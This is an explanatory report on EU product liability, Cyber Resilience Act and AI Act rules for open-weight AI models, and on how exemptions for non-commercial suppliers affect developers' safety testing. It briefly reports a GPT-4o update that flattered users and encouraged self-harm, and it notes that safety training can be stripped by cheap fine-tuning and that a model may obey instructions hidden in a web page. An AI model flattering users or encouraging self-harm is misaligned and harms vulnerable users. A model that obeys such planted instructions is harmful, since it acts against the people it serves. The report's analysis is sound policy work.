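# Does exempting non-commercial suppliers from liability help or hurt safety work on open-weight AI models?

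## Open-weight models, safety work and liability

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI have all published such models, mostly for free, and so have universities and nonprofit institutes. If one of these models contributes to an injury, the victim may seek compensation from its developer. But some liability rules exempt people who supply software outside a business. The main example is in the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Lawyers and AI researchers disagree about how such exemptions affect safety. Developers may test less if they face no claims, but the threat of claims may also stop them from publishing models that outsiders could have studied and improved.

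### What it means to publish the weights

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large language model has billions of them. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model on a suitable machine and can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) gives the example of an engineer who fine-tunes a general model on Stephen Sondheim's lyrics so that it writes like him. Many writers avoid calling these models "open source", partly because the download seldom includes the training data and partly because of licence terms. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 excludes companies with more than 700 million monthly users and lists forbidden purposes, and the standard definition of open-source software allows neither restriction.

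A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and sell access. The customer's program sends a request through an application programming interface (API), and the server runs the model and returns only the answer. The developer can see the traffic, so it can block a request, close an account or quickly replace the model with a repaired version. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a gradient of access, from models nobody outside the company can use, through web chat and API access, to downloadable weights, sometimes accompanied by the data and code.

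Once a developer publishes weights, it cannot take them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the old one. It would not be able to do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A developer can publish a corrected version, but as *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out, nobody can make users install it, and a user who wants to exploit the flaw has good reason not to.

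Safeguards are also easier to remove. Anyone who runs the model at home can easily switch off an external filter on its answers. Safety training inside the weights is a little harder to remove, but fine-tuning can undo it, for less than $200 in cases that Nobel and colleagues cite. So a developer has to take most of its precautions against harm before release. A liability rule meant to make developers careful has to influence them at that point, when no one has yet been injured and they can only guess at future uses.

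### Testing, documenting, restricting

Safety work on an open-weight model consists of testing it for dangerous behaviour, documenting the results, and restricting release or use in response.

Before publishing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to carry out malicious tasks to learn how much a hostile user could get out of it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the company delayed the release for additional testing and then judged the added danger insubstantial. Such fine-tuning is a more demanding test than questioning the finished model. A model that refuses dangerous requests in an ordinary test may comply after an hour of retraining, so the ordinary test gives only a lower bound on the harm the weights make possible.

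Developers usually document a model in a model card, which accompanies the weights and describes the training, test results and known limits. Casper and colleagues find that model cards often omit how much hazardous material the developer removed from the training data. Without these figures, other researchers have trouble working out why filtering reduced some models' knowledge of dangerous biology while a similar attempt on gpt-oss failed.

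The Chinese developer Z.AI initially restricted access to its model GLM-5.3 because it was worried that attackers as well as defenders could use it. Vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then offered wider access and an API, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. This account comes from *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI co-wrote. A developer can also restrict use through the licence, though a malicious user will ignore it.

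A delay in releasing a model's weights is, on its own, poor evidence of restriction in this sense. RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), an industry analyst's survey of the field, attributes most of the early delays between announcing a model and releasing its weights to safety reviews. Commercial motives are now the more likely explanation.

### One accident under two rules

Suppose a laboratory publishes a language model for free. A small company downloads it, builds it into a home-health app and sells subscriptions. A user with kidney disease asks the app what to take for back pain. The app recommends two weeks of ibuprofen at the full dose, and the user ends up on dialysis.

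The laboratory and the company are both possible defendants. The company is an integrator, a business that builds someone else's model into its own product. Real supply chains can involve more parties. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, distinguishes model providers from the adapters who modify a model, the services that host it and the developers who build applications on it. If an adapter had fine-tuned this model on medical text before the company found it, the parties would first have to argue about whose work introduced the error.

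Under negligence, the user has to prove that a defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. In a case against the laboratory, the court would ask whether it tested the model on medical questions and, if it noticed that the model overlooks kidney disease, whether it warned anyone. A laboratory that ran sensible tests and published the weakness could win, even though the model's advice was terrible.

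Under strict liability, the user has to prove that the product was defective, roughly that it was less safe than people may reasonably expect, and that the defect caused the injury. The user does not have to prove that the laboratory was careless, so a laboratory that tested for a year is as liable as one that tested for an afternoon if both released the same defect. Testing still benefits the laboratory, but only by helping it find the defect and then remove it or withhold the model.

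A commercial-status exemption frees a supplier from liability because it supplied the product outside a commercial activity. If the exemption covers the laboratory, the user can still claim against the company that sold the app. The laboratory pays nothing under that regime, whatever tests it ran or skipped, though a negligence claim under other law may survive. If the company has neither money nor insurance, the user may bear the loss.

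### Why anyone gives a model away

Many organisations give away the AI models they build, for very different reasons. Others are unwilling to. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

Some developers release weights to support research or the public good. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, presents its models as tools for researchers. Some research requires access to the weights, such as interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model. Other developers sell related products or services. Alibaba gives away versions of its Qwen models and charges businesses to host and run them on its cloud. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement to show that publishing weights does not rule out charging for services. IBM sells consulting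 and software around its Granite models. NVIDIA sells the chips that models run on, so a good free model can pay for itself through hardware sales.

Meta's reasons for releasing Llama were less direct. According to *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026), Meta calculated that outside developers would build on its design and make it a standard, rivals who charged for access would have to compete with a free product, and researchers would like working for a company that let them publish. The same kind of calculation can favour keeping a model closed. In *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), an economic study of the choice, a company that opens its model gives up immediate licence revenue in return for faster growth of the software around it, and a small company with few products of its own does better to stay closed.

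Calling software or a model "free" does not settle whether its supplier acts commercially. In "free software", the word refers to what users may do with the code, and a supplier may charge for it. In everyday speech it means a price of zero, but a business can supply something at no charge in order to earn money elsewhere, and under EU law that can count as commercial activity. The same difficulty arises in American copyright law, where the commercial nature of a use also matters. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) finds the answer unclear for Hugging Face, which hopes that users of free models will buy other services, and for Meta, whose free models form part of a for-profit platform. Traditional open-source software is not written only by volunteers either. In a 2020 survey of contributors, 48.7% said that their employer paid them for the work.

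### Two hypotheses

One view, which may be called the protection hypothesis, is that the exemption protects open research and safety work on open models. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for trouble and limit its exposure. An open developer would be liable for uses it cannot see, often without any revenue from the model to pay the damages. Bommasani and colleagues therefore warn that liability for downstream harm could chill the whole open ecosystem, and AI as Normal Technology's *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?* predicts a de facto ban. If developers withdraw, outside researchers lose the models they test. *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) treats this loss as central, arguing that open models have been at the forefront of safety and fairness research.

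This argument has two weaknesses. First, the warnings concern liability for whatever users do with a model, including versions they have modified. Liability for defects present at release is narrower and might deter fewer developers. Second, outside research comes after a release that nobody can reverse. It helps integrators and the makers of the next model, but it may do little about copies already in circulation.

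The rival view, the incentive hypothesis, is that the exemption removes a financial reason to take care and rewards developers for structuring releases to look non-commercial. Seger and colleagues doubt that all developers will assess risks voluntarily, and they list liability law among the tools governments could use to make them do so. Choi, in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, also objects on principle, arguing that immunity for open source rests on the discredited idea that charities need not pay for the harm they do.

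Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, expect companies to relabel ordinary product work to qualify for exemptions under a different law, the EU's AI Act, which relaxes some duties for research and open-source projects. Their precedents include Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research, but they acknowledge that little such behaviour under the AI Act is on record so far. The hypothesis also assumes that liability affects how careful developers are. A developer that fears for its reputation, or whose business customers insist on test results, may be just as careful without it.

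Both views predict that more developers publish when an exemption applies, so counting releases will not decide between them. Evidence for the protection hypothesis would have to show that developers withdraw models, or move them behind an API, when their exposure to claims rises, and that outsiders had done useful safety work on those models. The second point has some support. *Open Sourcing GPTs* documents a marked rise in research activity among language-model researchers after Meta released the first LLaMA, but that rise covers research of every kind, and liability did not cause the release.

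The incentive hypothesis would be more credible if exempt developers were found to test less, or publish less detailed documentation, than liable developers with similar budgets and similarly capable models. It would also be more credible if a company moved its releases into a research foundation just as a new liability rule took effect and kept earning the same hosting revenue.

Developers differ in their safety work for many reasons besides liability, so any comparison has to be between similar developers. Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks of the release of OpenAI's gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. All three are companies, so an exemption for non-commercial suppliers can hardly explain the difference.

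## Statute: the EU Product Liability Directive

The exemption for non-commercial software is a single sentence, Article 2(2), in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). This Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law and makes manufacturers strictly liable when a defective product injures someone. Member states must write the rules in its 24 articles into their own law. Courts can use its 64 recitals, which explain the legislators' reasons, to interpret the articles but not to override them. Most of the detail about open source is in recitals 14 and 15, so it carries less weight than it would in an article.

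The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The date was first printed as 9 December, and because the 1985 law covered only products from before that date, neither law covered products placed on the market on 9 December itself. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. A model that a company places on the market in November 2026 stays under the 1985 law, even if it injures someone years later.

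### Software as a product

Article 4(1) defines a product as any movable thing and now lists software by name. Recital 13 gives operating systems, apps and AI systems as examples and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Software counts as a product whether customers install it on their own device, reach it through the cloud or subscribe to it.

The directive still doesn't cover services unless a product depends on them, so courts will have to separate software that people use from services that a business performs with software. The European Law Institute, an independent body of European lawyers, proposes in *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) to draw this line by asking who uses the software. Someone who drives their own car uses a product, while a taxi passenger buys a service. To identify the user, the Institute would look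 at who chose the software, who decides when it runs, who enters the input and who checks the output. By these criteria, even a companion chatbot on the provider's server is a product. Downloaded weights are easier to classify as a product, since the person who downloads them runs them on their own machine and may never deal with the developer again.

Whether bare weights are software is less certain. Recital 13 excludes information from the definition of a product, including e-books, media files and "the mere source code of software". A weights file contains only numbers and does nothing until separate code loads it. The Directive does not define software, which the European Law Institute describes as a conscious choice by the drafters. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, defines software in terms of computer code, and a table of numbers fits that definition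 poorly. A defendant could add that the recital refers to AI systems and not to models, and that the legislators expressly added one kind of data file, the digital design that controls a machine such as a 3D printer, but did not add weights.

The arguments on the other side seem stronger. Unlike an e-book, which people read, weights have an effect only when a computer executes them, and harm through execution is one of the reasons in recital 13 for covering software. The European Law Institute makes a similar distinction in discussing *Krone*, a 2021 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful advice in a newspaper. If a social media platform displays a user's recipe for a horseradish poultice in which a typing error has turned eight minutes into eight hours, the platform has only passed on information. But if the platform's own AI system composes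 the same recipe from various sources, the Institute would hold the platform liable as the manufacturer of a defective system.

If a court refused to call weights software on their own, claimants could still argue that weights inside a commercial app are a component, which Article 4(4) defines as any item, "tangible or intangible", integrated into a product. If that argument also failed, a developer that published only the weights would not be liable under the Directive, whether or not it was a business, so the exemption would make no difference to it.

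### The open-source condition

Article 2(2) exempts free and open-source software that is "developed or supplied outside the course of ...". According to recital 14, the aim is to avoid hampering innovation or research. The recital does not mention safety work, and the exemption does not depend on whether the developer has done any.

Under the same recital, contributing to open-source software does not count as making it available on the market. Neither does putting it on an open repository, unless the supplier does so commercially. Supply by a nonprofit organisation "in principle" does not count as business activity. A supplier acts commercially if it charges for the software, or if it asks for personal data and uses the data for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

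The rule on personal data could affect the common precaution of asking for a name and an affiliation before allowing a download, which some developers use to turn away suspicious applicants. This use of the data screens people and does not improve the software, so recital 14, read literally, would make the supply commercial and penalise a laboratory for restricting access. The laboratory could reply that the recital covers only software supplied "in exchange for" data, and that it gains nothing from the data it collects. This reply is convincing if the laboratory deletes the forms after screening, but much less convincing if it adds the applicants to a marketing list.

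To qualify as open source, software must have openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, study, change and redistribute it. Many open-weight models have permissive licences that meet the licence requirement, but Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 does not, because it excludes the largest companies.

The source code requirement is harder to apply because lawyers have not settled what counts as a model's source code. It could be the short program that runs the model, which developers usually publish. It could be the weights, since people who fine-tune a model alter them directly. Or it could be the training code and data, without which nobody can rebuild the model or fully study how it came about. Recital 14 refers to code and not to data, which favours the less demanding definitions, but the freedom to study the software favours the most demanding one. Under that definition, most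 open-weight models would fail the test, including many from universities, though those universities would have another defence.

### Free supply and business character

Article 11(1)(a) exempts a manufacturer from liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing a product on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Under Article 4(7), making it available means supplying it as part of a commercial activity for others to distribute, consume or use, even if they pay nothing. Putting a product into service applies to products that nobody has marketed, and means first using them in the course of a commercial activity. So a laboratory that publishes weights outside any commercial activity has done neither and has a complete defence. A university can use this defence even if it releases a model under a research-only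 licence, which does not meet the definition of open source.

The same definitions keep many free releases inside the Directive. Under recital 26, free supply can have "an economic or business character", as with products supplied in a sponsoring campaign or made for a publicly funded service. The second example comes from a Danish hospital case under the 1985 law.

Article 7(c) of that law exempted a producer from liability if he could prove that he had not made the product for sale or any other distribution with an economic purpose, and had not made or distributed it in the course of his business. The leading interpretation is the Court of Justice of the European Communities' *Veedfald* (2001). In November 1990 Henning Veedfald was due to receive his brother's kidney at Skejby hospital. After surgeons removed the kidney, staff flushed it with a defective fluid made by another hospital's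 dispensary. An artery blocked, and the kidney became unusable. The county of Århus, which owned both hospitals, refused to pay compensation. It argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation and that hospitals funded entirely by taxpayers do not act for an economic purpose.

The Court rejected both arguments. A patient has to enter the hospital to receive treatment, so it was irrelevant that the fluid had never left the county's control. Public funding did not remove the "economic and business character" of making the fluid. The judges added that the exemption could have covered a charitable activity, but this was not one, and noted that the county had admitted that a private hospital would be liable in the same situation. They also held that courts must interpret the exemptions in Article 7 strictly.

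Under *Veedfald*, public funding alone does not make an AI laboratory non-commercial. But the hospital in that case treated an individual patient, as private hospitals do for money. The judgment applies less clearly to a laboratory that publishes weights for anyone to study, because it provides no such service. A university hospital that builds a diagnostic model and runs it on its own patients is much closer to the hospital in that case. The European Law Institute reads the new definition of putting into service as a continuation of *Veedfald*, though it leaves open whether the judgment applies where software and service are closely interwoven. The Court did not define charity, so it remains unclear how far the term covers open research.

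### What Article 2(2) adds

The defence in Article 11(1)(a) already protects non-commercial suppliers, and the legislators acknowledge in recital 14 that non-commercial open-source software is "by definition not placed on the market". In the table matching old articles with new ones, Article 11 corresponds to the old Article 7, and Article 2(2) has no predecessor. Article 2(2) therefore largely confirms an existing protection, though it may still change three things.

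One difference between Article 11(1)(a) and Article 2(2) is who bears the burden of proof. A defendant who relies on Article 11(1)(a) has to prove that it did not place the product on the market. Article 2(2) limits the scope of the whole Directive, so a court might require the claimant to show that the Directive applies. A hobbyist could then end a case early, possibly before having to disclose any evidence.

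Article 3 forbids member states to adopt stricter or milder rules than the Directive's, but recital 8 confines this ban to matters within the Directive's scope. Because Article 2(2) puts non-commercial open-source software outside that scope, a member state could arguably make its developers strictly liable under a purely national law. It could not do the same to suppliers of other non-commercial software, because they rely on a defence inside the Directive.

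The third is the word "or". Suppose a company trains a model as part of its business and gives the weights away. Read literally, Article 2(2) exempts the model if either its development or its supply was non-commercial, so the company need only show that giving the weights away was not a business act. Under the 1985 law, manufacture in the course of business was enough to prevent the exemption. But the literal reading also has the absurd result that a hobbyist's program would stay exempt even when a software company sold it, because it was developed outside business. Recitals 14 and 15 rule this out, since a company that sells such a program or builds it into a commercial product is liable for it. A more sensible reading applies the test to what each defendant did, which is development for a person who only wrote the software and supply for a person who passed it on.

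Even if a court required both development and supply to be non-commercial, the company could still rely on Article 11(1)(a), which depends only on whether the supply was commercial. Either way, the outcome depends on whether giving the model away was itself a commercial act. A company that releases a model to attract customers for its hosting or chips will struggle to argue that the release was non-commercial, while one that publishes an abandoned experiment unconnected to anything it sells has a better case. The strict interpretation in *Veedfald* would favour the claimant, but the Court applied it to a list of defences, and it may not extend to a clause on scope.

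### When a model is defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, not what the victim expected. Courts must consider, among other things, how the manufacturer presented the product, its foreseeable use, whether it can keep learning, and when it left the manufacturer's control. The article does not list the manufacturer's level of care as a factor.

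The way a developer presents a model gives it only limited protection from liability. The public may expect less of weights labelled as a research prototype than of a finished medical assistant. But according to recital 31, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes some misuse. A notice that the model does not give medical advice would therefore not be enough to defeat a claim by the patient with kidney disease who followed its advice on ibuprofen. Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is also responsible if that behaviour causes harm.

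Lawyers cannot yet predict how courts will apply this to language models. The European Law Institute points out that defects are the exception in ordinary products, whereas errors in software are constant and largely unavoidable, so an injury alone does not prove a defect. It is also unsettled whether a court may weigh the cost of a safer design against the benefit. Users can cheaply strip safety training out of open-weight models, so a court would also have to decide whether the public is entitled to expect a model that resists this. If so, Article 13(1) prevents the developer from reducing its liability by blaming the person who removed the safeguards.

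Article 10 makes it easier for the victim to prove the defect and the causal link. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the victim shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court presumes it and the defendant may try to disprove it. Recital 48 lists machine learning as an example of such complexity. The victim does not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

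### Who is liable

The manufacturer of the finished product is liable under Article 8, and so is the manufacturer of a defective component that made the product defective. The victim can claim the full sum from either. If a commercial developer's model caused the bad advice in the health app, both the developer and the app company are liable. The developer has a defence if the app's design caused the defect, for example if the app company told the model to ignore users' medical histories.

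If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, as most large open-weight developers are, the victim can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. Distributors are liable only if they fail to name a responsible company in the EU, or their own supplier, within a month of a request. The same rule applies to some online marketplaces and might cover a model-sharing site that distributes weights as part of its business, though the legislators clearly had shops and shopping platforms in mind.

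Someone who fine-tunes a model can become liable as a manufacturer. Under Article 8(2), this happens when a person substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee and also makes the product riskier. Oddly, this means that the more kinds of fine-tuning a developer describes in its risk assessment, the fewer of them count as substantial, and the fewer fine-tuners become liable alongside it.

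An open licence may cause a larger problem because it authorises everyone to modify the model, and under Article 4(5) a manufacturer controls any modification it authorises or consents to. A claimant could argue that every fine-tuned version is within the developer's control, so the developer loses the defence that the defect arose after release. Recital 18 offers some protection, because a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible or by failing to forbid it. But an open licence goes further by expressly permitting modification. If claimants won this argument, commercial developers would be liable for versions they had never seen, which is what supporters of the protection hypothesis fear. Exempt developers would not be affected.

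### Damage and other claims

The Directive entitles only natural persons to compensation, and only for the damage listed in Article 6: death, injury, medically recognised harm to mental health, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss or corruption of data not used for work. Victims can recover financial losses that follow from such damage, such as lost wages after an injury, and compensation for pain and suffering to the extent that national law allows. The Directive removes the old €500 threshold for property damage.

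The Directive does not cover pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without an injury or damage to property. The European Law Institute gives the example of flawed investment software that loses its user money. If criminals use an open-weight model to break into a bank, the bank has no claim against the developer under the Directive, whether or not the developer is exempt. The Directive also does not cover breaches of privacy or discrimination on their own. It does cover a suicide that a chatbot encouraged, but the family still has to prove that a defect caused the death, which the Institute expects to be difficult where a system's output only prompted a person to act. Much of what developers test for, such as help with cyberattacks on companies, therefore has little to do with their liability under the Directive, so exempting them from it can have little effect on those tests.

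Exempt developers can still face other claims, because Article 2(4)(b) preserves contractual claims and claims under national law on grounds other than a product's defectiveness, including negligence. Negligence rules differ between member states, and the European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have harmonised how victims prove such claims. A university that releases a model without testing its medical answers can still face a negligence claim. The exemption therefore removes strict liability but not liability for negligence. This weakens the incentive hypothesis, though how much depends on whether victims can win negligence claims in practice. Without the Directive's presumptions, a victim may find it very hard to prove what a laboratory should have done.

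### Five suppliers

A university that trains a model on a research grant and publishes it for free is probably exempt. It benefits from recital 14's rule of thumb on nonprofits, and *Veedfald* is not closely analogous because the university provides no service to the injured person. If the model's licence or missing training data disqualify it as open source, the university must prove under Article 11(1)(a) that the release was non-commercial. That would be difficult if the university also sold API access to the model, or had built it under contract for a company that wanted to market it.

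The same rule on nonprofits is the starting point for a foundation funded by donations from technology companies. Nothing in the Directive makes company funding decisive, just as public funding was not decisive in *Veedfald*. If the foundation trains its own models and publishes them without charging or collecting data, it is probably exempt. The result may be different if a donor trains a model and hands it to the foundation for release. Making available includes any supply "for distribution" in the course of a commercial activity, so the handover could itself place the model on the market, and the victim could claim from the donor. Moving releases into a foundation would then protect the foundation but not the company. Courts have not yet tested this argument, and the company would reply that a donation is not a commercial act.

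A company that gives its model away and sells hosting for it is probably liable, including to people who only used the free download. Article 4(7) expressly includes free supply, and a free model that brings in hosting customers has much the same function as a sponsoring campaign. The company's best counterargument is that the download and the hosting are separate supplies, and that recital 14 mentions only a price and personal data as signs of commerce. However, software supplied through the cloud is also a product, so if the download and the hosted model are the same product, the company has already placed it on the market by selling access. Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian entrepreneur about to launch his first app, writes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that he would not count on the exemption for a free tool on his company's website, though he is not quite sure.

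A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model and republishes it for free is exempt, because Article 8(2) makes a modifier liable only if the modified product reaches the market or goes into service, and both require a commercial activity. This can leave a victim with nobody to claim from. If the hobbyist's retraining introduced the defect, the original developer can argue that the defect arose after release and outside its control, unless the argument about open licences succeeds. Member states may, but need not, set up compensation schemes for victims who cannot recover from anyone.

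Under recital 15, a manufacturer that builds non-commercial open-source software into a commercial product (the integrator) is liable for defects in that software, and the software's developer is not. If a university's model caused the error in the health app, the app company could not recover the patient's compensation from the university under the Directive. A commercial model developer would have to contribute, unless it was a small enterprise and the integrator had waived its claim by contract. So an integrator has good reason to test an exempt developer's model itself, or to choose a model from a supplier that shares the liability. This moves some of the pressure to test from developers to integrators, who know how people will use their products but often cannot see how the developer trained the model.

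A business that uses a free model as a tool without building it into a product may escape liability under the Directive. The European Law Institute cites a 2011 French case in which a defective heated mattress harmed a patient during surgery. The hospital had no product liability for the mattress because another company had made it. By analogy, a clinic that runs a university's unmodified model on scans provides a service and is not a manufacturer. If the university is exempt, the patient has no strict liability claim under the Directive against either and has to rely on national law.

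### Progress in the member states

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the Directive into national law, and many will miss the deadline. The law firm Reed Smith surveyed all 27 in late summer (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026) and found that three had finished: Hungary in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July. Twelve had draft laws, among them Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Poland. Seven, including France, Ireland and Austria, had taken first steps. The firm found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

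Germany has since finished legislating. The press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced that the Bundestag had passed the act in the second week of October, and Januschewsky reports that it appeared in the federal law gazette on 27 October. Austria published a draft in October and took comments until 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament.

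The national laws will differ. Finland and Sweden propose to make it easier for victims to benefit from the presumptions by softening the requirement of "excessive" difficulty, and Finland will continue to deny manufacturers the development-risk defence, which covers defects nobody could have discovered at the time. None of the differences that Reed Smith lists concerns the open-source exemption. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three Reed Smith lawyers, expect the latecomers largely to copy the Directive's text. If they do, their laws will contain the same ambiguous "or" as Article 2(2).

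Delay matters to victims because a directive binds states and does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If a model released after 8 December injures someone in Spain before Spain has changed its law, the victim generally cannot rely directly on the Directive against a private developer. Spanish courts would have to apply the existing product liability law, interpreting it in line with the Directive as far as possible. That law implements the 1985 rules, which did not mention software.

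## Statute: the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act

The Product Liability Directive exempts some developers without imposing duties in return. Two other EU laws also treat open releases more lightly, but they do impose duties. The Cyber Resilience Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), sets security rules for software and connected devices. The AI Act, also from 2024, covers AI systems and the general-purpose models beneath them, such as large language models. Both apply in every member state without national legislation.

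Public authorities enforce the regulatory duties in both Acts and can step in before anyone is hurt. Neither Act compensates victims, although a breach can help a victim win a claim under the Directive.

### The commercial test in the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The manufacturer must assess the product's security risks, document the assessment and ship the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It must then deal with new vulnerabilities for as long as people are likely to use the product, normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

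Recital 15 lists several signs of commercial activity besides a price:

- charging more for technical support than it costs to provide;
- intending to monetise the product, for instance by offering a platform on which the manufacturer sells other services;
- requiring personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability;
- accepting donations that exceed the cost of designing, developing and providing the product, unless the recipient does not intend to make a profit.

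Recital 18 adds a more generous rule for free and open-source software. If the manufacturer does not monetise the software, supplying it is not commercial, regardless of who developed it or paid for its development. This avoids the problem with the words "developed or supplied" in the Directive. A company that gives away an abandoned experiment is not a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, even if its employees built the software on company time. A nonprofit is also exempt if all its earnings after costs serve nonprofit objectives. Alibaba's position is weaker, because using free models to attract cloud customers is close to the example in recital 15.

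The Commission published guidance on these tests in July 2026. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that the guidance treats paid enterprise editions as a sign of commercial activity. The March draft went into more detail on donations. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission publishes draft guidance* says donations would count as commercial if users effectively had to donate to get essential functions or updates. Under the draft, an organisation could also be the manufacturer of a paid version but have only light duties for a free community version.

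A company might try to escape the manufacturer's duties by moving its releases into a foundation. The March draft made that harder by linking responsibility to whoever publishes a project and effectively controls it, as Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act Commission issues first draft guidance* explains. A company that still made the foundation's decisions could therefore remain responsible.

These rules matter to model developers only if weights count as software under the Cyber Resilience Act, which is uncertain. Even if they do, the Act covers only part of safety work. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit. That arguably includes a model obeying instructions hidden in a web page, but it does not include a model recommending ibuprofen to a patient with kidney disease or writing malware whenever its user asks.

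### Open-source software stewards

Many businesses depend on open-source software that nobody sells. The Cyber Resilience Act therefore created the category of open-source software steward. A steward is a legal person, such as a foundation or a company, that systematically supports the development of specific open-source products intended for commercial use and ensures their viability, but is not their manufacturer. Under recital 19, this support can consist of hosting the code, governing the project or steering its development. Software is intended for commercial use if, for example, manufacturers that build it into their products regularly contribute to it or fund it.

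A nonprofit institute that maintains a family of models for years, with regular funding from companies that build on them, could be a steward if its models count as open-source software. A hobbyist could not be one, because a steward has to be a legal person. A university laboratory that publishes one model and then stops supporting it would not qualify either, because a steward has to provide sustained support. A developer that stops supporting its model therefore has fewer duties than one that maintains it, but the steward's duties are so light that they should rarely discourage maintenance.

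Article 24 requires a steward to adopt and document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of vulnerabilities. The steward must cooperate with market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, and show them the policy on request. If it takes part in developing the software, it must report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. It must also report severe incidents affecting the systems it provides for development. Article 24 does not require the steward to test the software itself.

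Stewards do not pay fines for any infringement, as the European Commission confirms on its open-source page. Under Recital 120, member states should not impose other financial penalties on them either. An authority can order a steward to correct its conduct, but a steward that ignores its duties does not become a manufacturer. It also keeps its exemption from strict liability, because the Directive's test does not depend on compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act.

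Manufacturers that build someone else's component into their products have firmer duties. Article 13 of the Cyber Resilience Act requires them to exercise due diligence, even when the component is open-source software that was never on the market. They might check the component's record of security updates or run additional tests. If they find a vulnerability, they must tell whoever maintains the component, and if they write a fix, they must share it. An exempt developer can thus receive security work from companies that use its software. The Commission may also set up voluntary schemes for certifying the security of open-source software, and manufacturers that use the software could pay for the certification.

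### Dates and guidance

Manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, even for products already on the market. They must send a first warning within 24 hours. Most other duties, including those of stewards, apply from 11 December 2027. Stewards appear to have until then to start reporting, because the September 2026 date applies only to Article 14 and their reporting duty is in Article 24. Products placed on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the remaining requirements unless someone substantially modifies them after that date.

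The Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 contains 67 practical examples, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) from cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the law. The Commission's guidance is not binding, but authorities will probably follow it. The Commission also maintains a list of frequently asked questions, which it last updated on 2 July. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* lists the status of stewards among the industry concerns that the final guidance left unresolved.

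### Open models under the AI Act

The AI Act expressly names models, so it covers them whether or not weights count as software. The amended text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including developers outside the EU. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video.

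Article 53(1) gives the provider of such a model four duties:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities, including how it tested the model and with what results;
- give information to businesses that want to build the model into their own systems;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open models from the two documentation duties, and Article 54(6) exempts those outside the EU from appointing a representative inside it. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

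To qualify, a provider must use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. It does not have to publish the training data or code. Many open-weight models that might not count as open source under the Directive can therefore qualify here.

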